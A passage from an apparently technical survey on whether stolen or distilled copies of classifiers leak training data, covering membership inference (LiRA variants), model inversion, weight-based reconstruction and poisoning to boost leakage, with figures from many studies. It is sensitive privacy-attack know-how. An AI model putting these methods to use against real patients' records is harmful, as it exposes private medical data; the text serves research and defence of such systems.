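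For a chest X-ray classifier, fidelity stayed near 96% and discrepancy below 4.4% at every dropout rate. But ambiguity rose from 30% at the lowest rate to 72% at the highest with Knockoff Nets, and from 33% to 74% with the other method. On the sentiment task, the Knockoff Nets variants kept a fidelity of 92% to 93% while ambiguity rose from 14% to 87%.

The ambiguity figures make the variants seem more different than they are. An image counts as ambiguous if even one of the 5,000 variants changes its label. If every variant had an independent 0.02% chance of changing the label of a given image, 63% of images would count as ambiguous, although any two variants would agree on almost every image. The low discrepancy on the X-rays suggests that something similar happened there. However, all the variants come from a single copy with the same architecture as the target, so Baltz and colleagues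 call their estimates conservative. Copies that an attacker trained separately could differ more.

Baltz and colleagues did not run any attacks on training data, but their result matters for membership inference because, even at 96% fidelity, the record being tested may be one on which equally good copies disagree. The copies can differ in their probabilities as well as their labels. On a set of retinal scans, Baltz and colleagues found that the probabilities varied widely even where fidelity was above 91%.

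A task-accurate copy may learn even less from the target. In *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) gave an attacker part of the target's training inputs, without labels, and labelled them with the target's probabilities, the target's labels or the true labels. The resulting models were almost equally accurate and learned at almost the same speed. A CIFAR-10 copy reached 79% accuracy with 10% of the inputs and 92% with half of them, compared with the target's 96%. They conclude that for an attacker with such data, the target is little more than a "labeling oracle", a service that tells the attacker what each picture shows.

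This conclusion depends on what the attacker already has. An attacker with only 1% of the CIFAR-10 training data gained a great deal from also querying the target on other images. Shafran and colleagues measured accuracy, not whether the copies reproduced the target's mistakes or its confidence on individual records, so the target's probabilities may still have carried extra information about its training set. But a copy's high accuracy is not evidence that it has learned anything about particular patients, because a model trained on true labels without querying the target is equally accurate.

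### What each attack needs from a copy

Model inversion can work with an approximate copy, as attacks on face classifiers show. The attack follows the gradient with respect to the input, which does not depend on how the neurons are scaled or ordered, so the attacker does not need the target's weights. The copy's gradients only have to lead the search towards images that the target also recognises. A high-fidelity copy may still fail at this, because fidelity measures agreement on ordinary images and the search may start from a blank one.

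Loss-based membership inference requires the target's probabilities as well as its labels. Attacks that use parameter gradients also depend on the scale of the neurons.

The most demanding attacks read the training records out of the weights. Haim, Yehudai and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, start from a theorem about long training. Take a ReLU network $\Phi$ that sorts records into two classes, labelled $+1$ and $-1$, by the sign of its output. Suppose that gradient descent continues after the network classifies every training record correctly. The weights keep growing, but their direction settles, and in the limit the weight vector $\theta$, suitably scaled, satisfies

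$$\theta = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda_i \, y_i \, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i), \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0 .$$

The weights are thus a sum of gradients at the training records $x_i$, weighted by coefficients $\lambda_i$. These coefficients are zero except for records on the margin, the ones the network classifies least confidently.

An attacker who knows $\theta$ can treat the training records as unknowns. Haim and colleagues start with random noise images and random coefficients, compute the right-hand side, and adjust the images and coefficients until the result matches $\theta$. They use at least twice as many candidate images as there are training records, since the attacker may not know exactly how many records there are.

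Their main targets had two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each, and they trained each target on 500 images until it made no errors. For the CIFAR-10 version, which separates animals from vehicles, the condition gives about 4.1 million equations, one per parameter, for about 1.5 million unknown pixel values. *ImpMIA* (2025) describes the result as dozens of nearly pixel-perfect training images. These are actual records, unlike the representative faces that model inversion produces.

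The theorem requires a network without skip connections (links that bypass a layer) and without constants beyond the first layer. According to *ImpMIA*, later extensions of the attack still work only for training sets of up to a few thousand examples and mostly for simple networks. *ImpMIA* uses the condition for membership inference. The attacker has a pool of candidate records and looks for those that best explain the weights, which is easier because the attacker no longer has to generate the records.

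These attacks assume that the attacker has the target's true weights. *No Prior, No Leakage* (2025), which re-examines them, also gives the attacker the full architecture and every weight. An ordinary trained copy would be useless for these attacks, however high its fidelity. If the attacker trains the copy in the same way as the target, using the target's labels, the theorem also applies to the copy, but with the attacker's queries in place of the patients' records. Solving the equation would therefore return the images that the attacker sent to the target.

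An exact copy looks more promising. Its neurons may have the wrong scale, which makes the equation fail even though the function is right, but the attacker can correct this. Because rescaling a neuron leaves $\Phi$ unchanged, the equation implies that the sum of the squares of each neuron's incoming weights, including its constant, must equal the sum of the squares of its outgoing weights. This condition determines the scale, though only approximately for a network whose training stopped after finitely many steps.

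Getting the copy is the harder problem. The CIFAR-10 network of Haim and colleagues has about 40 times as many parameters as the largest network that Carlini and colleagues extracted, and its layers are more than 60 times as wide as those on which Liu and colleagues' extraction failed at the seventh layer. Haim and colleagues used the real weights throughout, so their results do not show how much error or how many missing weights the reconstruction could tolerate. Until someone runs the reconstruction on a network stolen through queries, the combined attack remains theoretical and limited to small networks.

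## What a copy can reveal about the training data in principle

Attackers can recover a network's exact weights only if the network is small, so most would have to train a copy instead. Researchers nevertheless often treat a stolen model as equivalent to white-box access. In *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) study how attackers can combine attacks on a deployed model, for example by using property inference to improve attribute inference. They exclude model stealing because it "essentially transforms a black-box model into a white-box model".

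The reasoning behind this view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. By querying the target model, an attacker can train a copy that gives the same predictions.
2. A copy that gives the same predictions also has the gradients and activations that white-box attacks use.
3. White-box attacks reveal more about the training data than black-box attacks do.
4. Therefore, a black-box attacker who steals the model can do as well as a white-box attacker.

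Attackers can often build a copy whose predictions roughly match the target's. For example, Baltz and colleagues' copies of a chest X-ray classifier gave the same label as the target on about 96% of images, although equally good copies may disagree about individual patients. It is much less clear that such a copy reproduces the target's gradients and activations, or that these reveal more about the training data than the predictions do.

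### What matching predictions carry over

Take a patient's record with input $x$ and correct label $y$. For a classifier trained with the usual loss, the gradient with respect to the parameters $\theta$ is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \sum_k \big(p_k - \mathbb{1}[k = y]\big)\, \nabla_\theta z_k(x) ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability the model assigns to class $k$ and $z_k$ is the logit for that class. The term in brackets is the prediction error. If the copy's probabilities for this patient match the target's, the errors match too. But the attacker could have computed these errors without any copy, by sending $x$ to the target and reading off the probabilities.

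White-box access adds the other term, $\nabla_\theta z_k(x)$, which describes how each logit responds to small changes in the parameters. This term depends on the weights, and very different weights can produce the same predictions. A copy that matches the target's predictions is therefore guaranteed to match only the part of the target's gradient that a black-box attacker already has.

When Nasr and colleagues trained a network on customers' shopping records, the gradients shrank on the training records but not on other records. Training a copy likewise shrinks its gradients on the attacker's queries. The copy's gradient on a patient's record that the attacker never sent is small only if the copy happens to predict that patient confidently and correctly.

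In some networks, most of the information a white-box attack uses may be close to the outputs. When Nasr and colleagues attacked AlexNet, an older image classifier, they reached 74.2% accuracy using only its outputs, 75.1% using only the gradients of the last layer, and 75.15% using those of the last four layers. A good copy of this AlexNet might preserve nearly all of the white-box attack's success, but the attacker would gain less than one percentage point over using the outputs alone.

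Model inversion follows input gradients, and a copy that closely matches the target throughout a region of inputs will usually have similar input gradients there.

### The limit set by the query record

However the attacker trains the copy, everything it contains about the patients must have come through the target's answers or from data the attacker already had. Write $Q$ for the query record, $A$ for the attacker's auxiliary data and $R$ for the random numbers used in training, such as the initial weights. The copy is then some function of these:

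$$g = \mathrm{Train}(Q, A, R) .$$

By the data processing inequality, a standard result in information theory, no computation on data can add information about where the data came from. Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues (2023) apply this to knowledge distillation in *Students Parrot Their Teachers*. They point out that attacks on a student model can be no more powerful than attacks on its teacher, and that the student cannot contain more sensitive information than the teacher's answers. They also note that model stealing often resembles distillation, with the target as the teacher and the copy as the student.

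For membership inference, the limit is easy to derive. Let $P_1(q)$ be the probability that the attacker ends up with the data $q$, meaning the query record together with the auxiliary data, if a certain person was in the training set. Let $P_0(q)$ be the same probability if the person was not. Training a copy and attacking it amounts to a procedure that takes $q$ and answers "member" with some probability $\varphi(q)$ between 0 and 1. The gap between its true positive rate (TPR) and its false positive rate (FPR) is

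$$\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR} = \sum_q \varphi(q)\,\big(P_1(q) - P_0(q)\big) \;\le \sum_{q:\,P_1(q) > P_0(q)} \big(P_1(q) - P_0(q)\big) .$$

The sum is largest if the procedure outputs "member" exactly when $P_1(q)$ exceeds $P_0(q)$. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they never overlap. If the distance is 0.3, no attack on the copy can have a true positive rate more than 0.3 above its false positive rate. An attack that wrongly flags 10% of non-members can then correctly flag at most 40% of members, and its accuracy on an equal mix of members and non-members cannot exceed 65%.

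Here is an example in which the query record consists of one rounded answer:

| Target's answer | Probability if the person was in the training set | Probability if not | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | −0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.2 | +0.3 |

The total variation distance is 0.3. The best attack guesses "member" when the answer is 0.9, which finds 50% of members and flags 20% of non-members. Suppose the attacker's training procedure produces the same copy whether the answer is 0.8 or 0.9. The best attack on the copy guesses "member" for either answer. It finds 80% of members but flags 60% of non-members, so the gap between the two rates shrinks from 0.3 to 0.2. Other training procedures might preserve the gap, but none can widen it.

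Total variation gives a loose limit when the attacker must keep false positives very rare. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is 30.1% of members, but the best attack in the example finds only 0.25%, because even an answer of 0.9 is 2.5 times as likely for a member as for a non-member. The data processing inequality also gives a tighter limit. At every false positive rate, an attack on the copy finds at most as many members as the best attack on the query record and auxiliary data.

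The best possible attack on the query record may be one that nobody knows how to carry out, so an attack on the copy can still beat every known attack on the record. Jagielski and colleagues suggest that training a student may make the information in the teacher's answers easier to find, perhaps by interpolating between those answers.

The limit also does not determine whether an attack on the copy reveals more than a direct attack that sends different queries. If the attacker never sent Alice's record while making the copy, a direct attack that sends it gets an answer that is not in the query record. If the attacker did send Alice's record while making the copy, the copy can at best reproduce an answer that the attacker already has.

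### What the attacker already knows

The limit assumes that the attacker learns about the target's training only through the queries and the auxiliary data. The limit is simplest to apply when the auxiliary data do not depend on whether the person was in the training set. Public radiographs from other hospitals would normally meet this condition, but a leaked list of the patients whose records the hospital used would not. An attacker with that list could look up who was in the training set without making a copy.

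Even auxiliary data that contain nothing about Alice's membership can make the target's answers more revealing. Suppose a service returns only the average age of its training patients. The average alone is poor evidence about whether Alice is one of them, but an attacker who knows the ages of all the other patients can calculate the average with and without Alice's age and see which one matches. A total variation distance of 0.3 is therefore specific to what an attacker knows, and it may be larger for an attacker who knows more.

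When an attacker recovers the weights exactly, the inequality still holds, but it no longer rules out anything that a white-box attacker could do. If the attacker solves for the parameters of a logistic regression, the answers and the parameters determine each other, so they contain the same information about the patients. The same is true of a neural network whose weights the attacker recovers exactly, except for any information in the scale and order of the neurons, which queries cannot reveal.

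For large networks, the answers an attacker collects usually leave most of the weights undetermined. For example, 50,000 queries to a ten-class model return nine independent probabilities each, or 450,000 numbers in total, far fewer than ResNet-50's 25 million parameters. The copy can still reveal whether a particular example was in the training data, because membership is a single yes-or-no fact and one unusual answer may be enough to expose it.

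### Whether parameters reveal more than outputs

If the outputs already contain everything useful for membership inference, an attacker gains no accuracy from the target's parameters, let alone from a copy's. Nasr and colleagues' gradient attack is the best-known evidence that parameters do help, but the size of the advantage is uncertain. The black-box accuracy of 54.5% comes from the introduction to their paper, which gives it for a type of network called DenseNet. Their detailed results list 67.7% for the black-box attack on a DenseNet with the same test accuracy:

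| Target model | Attack using outputs | Attack using gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, photographs | 67.7% | 74.3% |
| ResNet, photographs | 62.2% | 64.3% |
| AlexNet, photographs | 74.2% | 75.1% |
| Network trained on Texas hospital records | 63.0% | 68.3% |
| Network trained on shopping records | 67.6% | 73.4% |

By these figures, gradients add one to seven percentage points. For the photographs, the attacker also had considerable help from knowing 25,000 of the 50,000 training images, which they used to train the attack. When Nasr and colleagues trained the white-box attack on a shadow model instead, its accuracy on the DenseNet was 64.2%. A version that used no known members and grouped records by their gradients reached 71.2%.

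Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019), in *White-box vs Black-box*, argued that the best possible attack needs only the loss. They assume that training is random and produces the parameters $\theta$ with probability

$$P(\theta \mid D) \propto \exp\Big(-\sum_{r \in D} \ell(\theta, r) \,/\, T\Big) ,$$

where $D$ is the training set, $\ell(\theta, r)$ is the loss on record $r$ and the temperature $T$ controls how random the training is. Adding a record $z$ to the training set multiplies this expression by $e^{-\ell(\theta, z)/T}$, after which the probabilities have to be rescaled to sum to one. With the other training records fixed, the evidence for membership is therefore

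$$\log \frac{P(\theta \mid z \text{ in the training set})}{P(\theta \mid z \text{ not in it})} = \frac{\tau(z) - \ell(\theta, z)}{T} .$$

Here $\tau(z)$ is a typical loss on $z$ for models trained without it. Since $\tau(z)$ does not depend on the target's parameters, those parameters matter only through the target's loss on $z$, which the attacker can compute from one returned probability. Suppose $T = 1$ and the target's loss on a patient is 0.1. If models that never saw the patient typically have a loss of 0.12, the target's parameters are only 1.02 times as likely if the patient was in the training set as if the patient was not. If the typical loss is 2.3, they are nine times as likely. LiRA makes a similar correction by comparing the target's loss with the losses of shadow models.

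Sablayrolles and colleagues also tried an attack that uses the model's parameters. It compares them with parameters trained on separate data and checks whether they differ in the direction that training on the record would have moved them. On logistic regression, this attack was right 57.0% of the time in their smallest experiment, compared with 54.4% for an attack that applies a single threshold to the loss. In the largest experiment, the figures were 51.8% and 51.0%. These results do not contradict the theorem, because the loss attack used the same threshold for every image instead of a separate $\tau(z)$ for each.

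The argument for model stealing is also strongest for logistic regression. An attacker can copy the parameters almost perfectly, so the parameter-based attack should work as well on the copy as on the target. Sablayrolles and colleagues could not use this attack on neural networks, whose parameters cannot be compared directly. An attacker with a trained copy of a network faces the same obstacle.

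Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, reject the assumption behind the theorem. The formula for $P(\theta)$ fits a special training method that adds carefully chosen noise and shrinks its steps towards zero. Developers normally use stochastic gradient descent, which takes steps of a substantial size and stops after finitely many. For this method, Suri and colleagues derive a different optimal score. Leaving out the terms for weight decay (a penalty on large weights), it is

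$$\frac{\ell(\theta, z)}{1 + \mu} - \frac{1}{\eta} \left( \frac{1}{n} \big\lVert H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta, z) \big\rVert^2 + 2\, \big(H^{-1} \nabla L_0(\theta)\big) \cdot \big(H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta, z)\big) \right) ,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\mu$ is the momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next), $n$ is the number of records and $L_0$ is the average loss on the other training records. The Hessian $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training loss, which describe how sharply the loss curves around the trained parameters. The vector $H^{-1} \nabla \ell(\theta, z)$ estimates how strongly the record pulls on the parameters and in which direction. The score combines the size of this pull with its alignment with the pull of the other records. Surprisingly, a higher loss on the record raises the first term. Suri and colleagues argue that the remaining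 terms outweigh this effect, so a low loss still points to membership.

Suri and colleagues' derivation assumes that the loss is roughly quadratic near the trained parameters and that removing one record changes neither its curvature nor its minimum. Their theorem does not establish how much better the white-box attack is than the best possible black-box attack, which they leave as an open question.

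In experiments, the white-box attack beat LiRA on some models and lost on others. On a small network trained on shopping records, it had an AUC of 0.703, compared with 0.644 for LiRA, and at a false positive rate of 0.1% it found 7.5% of members, compared with 1% for LiRA. On a larger network trained on fewer shopping records, the white-box attack had an AUC of 0.691, compared with 0.843 for LiRA. Retuning one setting raised the white-box attack's AUC to 0.768, still below LiRA's, but it then found 12.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, compared with 9.1% for LiRA.

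The white-box attack had a large advantage in these tests because it used every training record except the one being tested. To check whether this explained its success, Suri and colleagues compared it with a black-box attack that had the same knowledge. The white-box attack still did better, with an AUC of 0.791 against 0.737, but it depended heavily on knowing the other records. When it had only 90% of them, its AUC fell to 0.733, and the share of members it identified at a false positive rate of 0.1% fell from 19% to 4%. The researchers therefore recommend the method for auditing one's own models and do not present it as a better attack for outsiders.

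*ImpMIA* needs less knowledge of this kind. It looks for the candidate records whose gradients best add up to the target's weights. The paper compares it with LiRA on a ResNet-18, a common image classifier, first with LiRA's usual information about the target's training and then without it. The table shows some of these results alongside those of Suri and colleagues. CINIC-10 is a larger collection of photographs in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10.

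| White-box attack | Target and setting | Measure | White-box | LiRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suri and colleagues | shopping records, small network | AUC | 0.703 | 0.644 |
| Suri and colleagues | clothing pictures, small network | AUC | 0.594 | 0.578 |
| Suri and colleagues | odd or even digits, linear model | AUC | 0.542 | 0.568 |
| *ImpMIA* | CINIC-10, training details known | members found with no false positives | 2.28% | 5.03% |
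| *ImpMIA* | CINIC-10, training details unknown | members found with no false positives | 2.47% | 0.66% |

LiRA did worse without the training details because its shadow models no longer behaved like the target. *ImpMIA* uses no shadow models, but it works best when the attacker's pool of candidates contains most of the training set. When the pool held only 10% of the CIFAR-10 training set, *ImpMIA* found 0.94% of members with no false positives and LiRA found 1.20%. Which attack does better depends on what else the attacker knows.

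*LeakBoost* (Kravchik Taub, Grabovski and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gains. Its attack starts from random noise and changes the pixels until the noise produces nearly the same activations as the candidate image. It then applies an existing gradient-based membership test to the result. On CIFAR-10, this raised the test's AUC from 0.578 to 0.885 for AlexNet and from 0.534 to 0.811 for a small vision transformer, but the AUC fell slightly for a DenseNet and a ResNet-18. The paper compares the attack only with other white-box attacks, so these figures do not show that it beats LiRA. The transformer result is surprising because that network classified 72% of its training images and 68% of the test images correctly, a small difference for a model that leaks so much. That result would be worth replicating before anyone relies on it.

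The newer results show that parameters can add a good deal in some settings, but other researchers still consider the advantage of white-box access small. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) describes the gains as sometimes marginal and the final loss as the strongest single predictor of membership. *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference* likewise treats black-box attacks as nearly as effective. That is fair for many white-box attacks: in the *ImpMIA* experiments on CIFAR-10, two older white-box attacks found at most 0.01% of members with no false positives, while LiRA, a black-box attack, found 0.17%.

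Both sides of this dispute suggest that a trained copy adds little for an attacker. If the loss is sufficient, the attacker can get it by querying the target once per person. If parameters reveal more, the additional information lies in the gradients and curvature at the target's own weights, which a trained copy does not reproduce. An attacker who recovers the weights exactly could benefit. The small shopping-records network that Suri and colleagues attacked has roughly 22,500 parameters, fewer than the largest network Carlini and colleagues extracted. But Suri and colleagues used the real weights, and their attack also requires the other training records.

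### What copying can still gain

A copy may be useful to an attacker even if it contains no more information than the answers used to build it. The clearest gain is access to gradients with respect to the input, which take many queries to estimate, as the attack on the face recogniser showed. With a copy, the attacker can compute as many of these gradients as a model inversion search needs.

The attacker can also work on the copy offline, without query charges or rate limits and without the owner seeing. Jagielski and colleagues point out that an attacker can test the copy for membership without directly querying the target. A direct attack normally sends the victim's record, or slightly altered versions of it, to the service, and the owner may notice or log these queries.

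Finally, an attacker can use one set of queries to attack many people, as with the 40 faces. If copying takes $N$ queries and a direct attack takes $m$ queries per person, copying needs fewer queries in total once there are more than $N/m$ victims. If $N$ is 50,000 and the direct attack needs 1,000 queries per person, that threshold is 50 victims. The simple loss attack needs only one query per person, which raises the threshold to 50,000.

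The attacker can choose the victims after making the copy. If the hospital later takes its model offline, or retrains it after a patient withdraws consent, the attacker can keep testing records against the copy of the old version.

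## Membership information that passes into a copy

An attacker can copy the hospital's model without sending it Alice's radiograph, and the copy may still reveal that the hospital trained on her record. This is because training on one record also changes a model's answers to other inputs, and the attacker trains the copy on those answers. Jagielski and colleagues measured how much membership information passes this way from a teacher (the target) to its distilled student (the copy).

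### The likelihood ratio attack

Their attacks are all variants of LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. To test a record with input $x$ and correct class $y$, the attacker takes four steps:

1. The attacker trains shadow models on random sets of similar data, some with the record and some without it.
2. The attacker notes the probability $p$ that each shadow model assigns to the correct class, and converts it into a score, $\phi(p) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}$. These scores roughly follow a normal curve, which neither the probabilities nor the losses do.
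3. The attacker fits one normal curve to the scores of the models trained with the record, with mean $\mu_{\text{in}}$ and variance $\sigma_{\text{in}}^2$, and another to the scores of the models trained without it.
4. The attacker queries the target model with $x$, computes its score $s$, and takes the ratio of the heights of the two curves at that point:

$$\Lambda = \frac{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{in}}, \sigma_{\text{in}}^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s;\, \mu_{\text{out}}, \sigma_{\text{out}}^2)} .$$

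If the ratio exceeds a threshold, the attacker guesses "member". In an example with two radiographs, the target model assigns 99% (a score of 4.6) to the correct diagnosis for each, and all the curves have a standard deviation of 1.

| Radiograph | Mean score of models trained with it | Mean score of models trained without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual | 5 | 2 | 27 |
| Typical | 5 | 4.5 | 0.93 |

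The target's confidence on the unusual radiograph is 27 times as likely if the hospital trained on that image as if it did not. For the typical radiograph, the same confidence is very weak evidence against membership, because almost any model would be that confident. The simple loss attack can't distinguish these cases. At a false positive rate of 0.1% on the image classifier, it found no members, while LiRA found 8.4% of them.

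The attacker can reuse the shadow models for many records by training each model on a random half of the available data, so that every record is in about half of the training sets. An "offline" version of the attack needs less computation. It uses no models trained on the record and measures only how unusual the target's confidence would be for a non-member. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it found at most a fifth fewer members than the full attack.

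### Two ways to attack a copy

The simplest way to extend LiRA to a copy is to keep the first three steps and read the score $s$ from the copy instead of the target. Jagielski and colleagues call this Transfer LiRA. The attacker needs data similar to the target's training data but does not need to know which inputs were used to make the copy.

This version can fail because a copy is usually less sensitive to the record than the target was. Suppose that copies of models trained on the unusual radiograph have a mean score of 2.9 and copies of other models a mean of 2.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.5. A copy that scores 2.9 then probably comes from a model trained on the radiograph. But Transfer LiRA compares 2.9 with the curves for target models, which are centred on 5 and 2, and gets a ratio of 0.17, which suggests that the radiograph was a non-member.

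End-to-End LiRA avoids this mistake by imitating the whole process. The attacker trains shadow versions of the target with and without the record, sends each the inputs used to make the real copy, trains a shadow copy on each set of outputs, and fits the two curves to the shadow copies. In the example, the ratio becomes 2.7.

This version requires the attacker to know which inputs the copy was trained on. That is a strong assumption for an outsider who downloads someone else's distilled model, but a model thief knows the inputs because they chose them. The thief is less likely to know how the owner trained the target. Both versions depend on imitating that training, and in the *ImpMIA* experiments, direct LiRA found far fewer members when the attacker lacked such details.

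### How much survived

Jagielski and colleagues tested both versions on photographs from CIFAR-10, shopping records (Purchase100), Texas hospital records (Texas100) and Wikipedia text (WikiText103). On CIFAR-10, they first removed 5,275 duplicates, then drew the targets' training sets from 30,000 photographs and trained the copies on the targets' answers to 14,725 others. For the shopping and hospital data, each of these two groups contained 20,000 records. They used 100 shadow models for calibration and ran each attack on more than 1,000 models. This let them compute each record's attack accuracy, the share of models for which the attack judged its membership correctly.

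On average, copying reduced both the accuracy of the attack and its true positive rate at low false positive rates, but some records benefited much less than others. A photograph that the attack got right 90% of the time on the target and 83% of the time on the copy lost seven percentage points of exposure. The least protected 5% of records lost less than 8 points on CIFAR-10, less than 5 on the shopping records and less than 4 on the hospital records. Records that were more exposed on the target also tended to be more exposed on the copy. Under Transfer LiRA, too, many records remained about as exposed as before.

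A small drop in attack accuracy matters only if the record was exposed to begin with, since an accuracy of 52% has little room to fall. The 5% figures do not separate such records from exposed ones, although Jagielski and colleagues conclude that the most vulnerable examples often gain little protection from distillation. Each accuracy also has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so the difference between two has a standard error of about 2 points. Picking the records with the smallest drops therefore favours those whose two measurements happened to be close together, and the least protected records are probably a little better protected than the figures suggest.

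These experiments show that membership information passes into the copy, but because LiRA uses only a model's outputs, they do not show whether the copy's parameters help to extract it.

### Leakage through answers about other inputs

To find out how the information reaches the copy, Jagielski and colleagues designed an attack that uses only the target's answers to the copy's training inputs. It never queries any model about the record under test. For a record $j$ and another input $i$, they compared shadow models trained with and without record $j$, and fitted a normal curve to each group's scores on input $i$. They then multiplied the ratios for several inputs:

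$$\Lambda_j = \prod_{i \in S_j} \frac{\mathcal{N}(s_i;\, \mu_{ij}^{\text{in}}, (\sigma_{ij}^{\text{in}})^2)}{\mathcal{N}(s_i;\, \mu_{ij}^{\text{out}}, (\sigma_{ij}^{\text{out}})^2)} .$$

The attack worked only after two changes. The score $s_i$ had to be the target's logit for the class of record $j$ rather than for the class of input $i$, and the set $S_j$ had to contain only the inputs with the largest gap between the two means. On CIFAR-10, $S_j$ contained ten inputs for each record.

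One of the records was a photograph of a red parrot, labelled "bird". The attack used the model's outputs on ten other photographs to predict whether the parrot was in the training set, and was correct 73% of the time. Only two of the ten showed birds. The others had similar red hues, and training on the parrot made a model score them as slightly more bird-like. The attack was correct 78% of the time for a yellow car and 74% for a yellow truck, but the most informative photographs for those records were mostly from the same class as the record.

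These are some of the most exposed records. Over CIFAR-10 as a whole, the indirect attack found only 0.1% of members at a false positive rate of 0.01%, though that is ten times as many as guessing would find. The attack also took a lot of computation. Jagielski and colleagues used 4,000 shadow models for their main results, though 100 were enough to beat guessing.

Attacking the copy worked better than attacking the answers used to train it. This is consistent with the data processing inequality, under which no attack on the copy can beat the best possible attack on the answers. The indirect attack, which targets the answers, is weaker than that because it treats them as independent and uses one logit from each of only a few.

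Suppose that training on Alice's record shifts the target's answers to 400 other inputs, each by a twentieth of a standard deviation, and that the answers otherwise vary independently. An attack that adds up the evidence from all 400 answers is right 69% of the time, but one that uses only ten is right 53%. In practice some answers shift more than others and the attack keeps the most informative ones, so it would lose less accuracy than this. A copy trained on all the answers may combine much of this evidence in its prediction for Alice's radiograph, and End-to-End LiRA then needs only that prediction. Jagielski and colleagues' suggestion of interpolation is similar, but they did not test it separately.

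*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a review, reports that Naretto and colleagues found membership inference more successful on decision trees built to imitate black-box models than on the black-box models themselves. This looks even more like a violation of the limit, but a weak direct attack could explain it. Another possible explanation is that the trees were fitted directly on the private records, which a stolen copy is not.

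### Recovering what the target memorised

Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, isolated the transfer of memorised information by using data with no general pattern to learn. They assigned random labels to random inputs and trained a target until it had memorised them. They then trained a copy on the target's probabilities for some of the inputs and tested whether it could predict the labels of the rest. Since the labels were random, the copy could beat guessing only by picking up what the target had memorised.

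For logistic regression, the equation-solving attack of Tramèr and colleagues explains how membership information passes into a copy. If a target with 1,600 weights has memorised about 2,000 random labels, its outputs for 80% of the inputs give slightly more than 1,600 equations. These are enough to solve for the weights, which reproduce the other 20% of the labels. With fewer outputs, the copy recovers the weights only partly but can still predict the remaining labels better than chance.

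Larger models leaked in the same way. Behrens and Zdeborová had a GPT-2 language model memorise 6,000 random number sequences, each assigned to one of 1,000 classes. Copies trained on its answers to 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences correctly classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the rest, respectively, compared with 0.1% for random guessing.

In a smaller network, setting the lowest probabilities in each answer to zero reduced the copy's accuracy on the labels it had not seen. Some of the information about memorised records was therefore in the probabilities of very unlikely classes, which fits the parrot's effect on the "bird" score of photographs without birds.

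The experiments gave the copy an important advantage by training it on inputs from the target's own training set, which a thief would not normally have. They also measured label recovery rather than membership inference, so they are better evidence about the mechanism than about the size of the risk.

### What makes a copy leak more

Near-duplicates increase the leakage. When Jagielski and colleagues put the duplicates back into CIFAR-10, their attacks worked better on records with a near-duplicate among the copy's training inputs. Two radiographs of the same patient might have a similar effect, but the experiments did not include medical images. An attacker could also add altered versions of Alice's radiograph to the queries, but would then lose the advantage of not querying the target about her.

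An attacker who can tamper with the hospital's training set can poison it by adding wrongly labelled records. Earlier work had shown that this makes the membership of chosen records easier to infer from the target's answers to those records. Jagielski and colleagues found that the target's answers to other inputs also leaked more about them. A record targeted this way leaked about as much through other answers as an unpoisoned record whose membership was equally easy to infer from the target's answer to the record itself.

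The temperature used in distillation has a smaller effect. Distillers often divide the logits $z_k$ by a temperature $H$ before converting them into probabilities:

$$q_k = \frac{e^{z_k / H}}{\sum_j e^{z_j / H}} .$$

With logits of 4, 2 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 87%, 12% and 2%, and a temperature of 4 gives 51%, 31% and 19%. Higher temperatures make the differences between unlikely classes count for more in training. At temperatures close to zero, the probabilities contain almost no information beyond the predicted label. Jagielski and colleagues found that lowering the temperature $H$ from 4 to 0.1 cut the true positive rate by a factor of about four at a false positive rate of 0.1%, while the copies stayed about equally accurate. Behrens and Zdeborová also found more leakage at higher temperatures, although extremely high temperatures make all the probabilities equal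 and destroy the information.

An earlier evaluation of distillation as a defence found that high temperatures reduced leakage. Jagielski and colleagues suspect that leakage fell because the copies in that evaluation had become less accurate. In model stealing, the attacker controls the temperature, because anyone who receives precise probabilities can recover the differences between the logits and rescale them before training the copy.

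The target's training probably matters more than any of these choices. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* tested LiRA run directly on models trained with ordinary precautions against overfitting. On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 0.1%, LiRA identified 10.3% of a standard model's training set. Stronger regularisation lowered this to 2.7%, and starting from a model pretrained on other images lowered it to 0.5%. Test accuracy rose from 93.6% to 94.1% and 97.0%, respectively.

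Attackers also have to set their threshold without knowing which records are members. When the study's simulated attacker used shadow models to set a very strict threshold and only 1% of the candidates were members, on average 67% of the positive guesses against the regularised model were right. Which records crossed such thresholds varied greatly from one training run to the next. A real thief has one copy of one target, so a record's average accuracy over 1,000 models does not measure how certain the thief can be. The study did not attack copies, but a copy cannot leak more than its target, so these precautions should protect against attacks on either.

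### A face recogniser that hid photographs but not people

In an earlier study, *FaceLeaks*, Liew and Takahashi (2020) found that attacks on individual records failed. They built three services on a network trained to recognise 8,631 people. One returned the 512 numbers with which the network describes a face, one returned the distance between two such descriptions, and one identified which of 20 new people a photograph showed. They then tried to infer from the services' answers what was in the original network's training set.

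They collected 50 photographs each of 200 people from the training set and 200 other people. Attacks on individual photographs, or on pairs in the case of distances, were mostly close to guessing. They did better by combining all the photographs of a person and asking whether that person was in the training set:

| Service returns | AUC for one photograph or pair | AUC for a person |
|---|---|---|
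| Description of the face | 0.52 | 0.71 |
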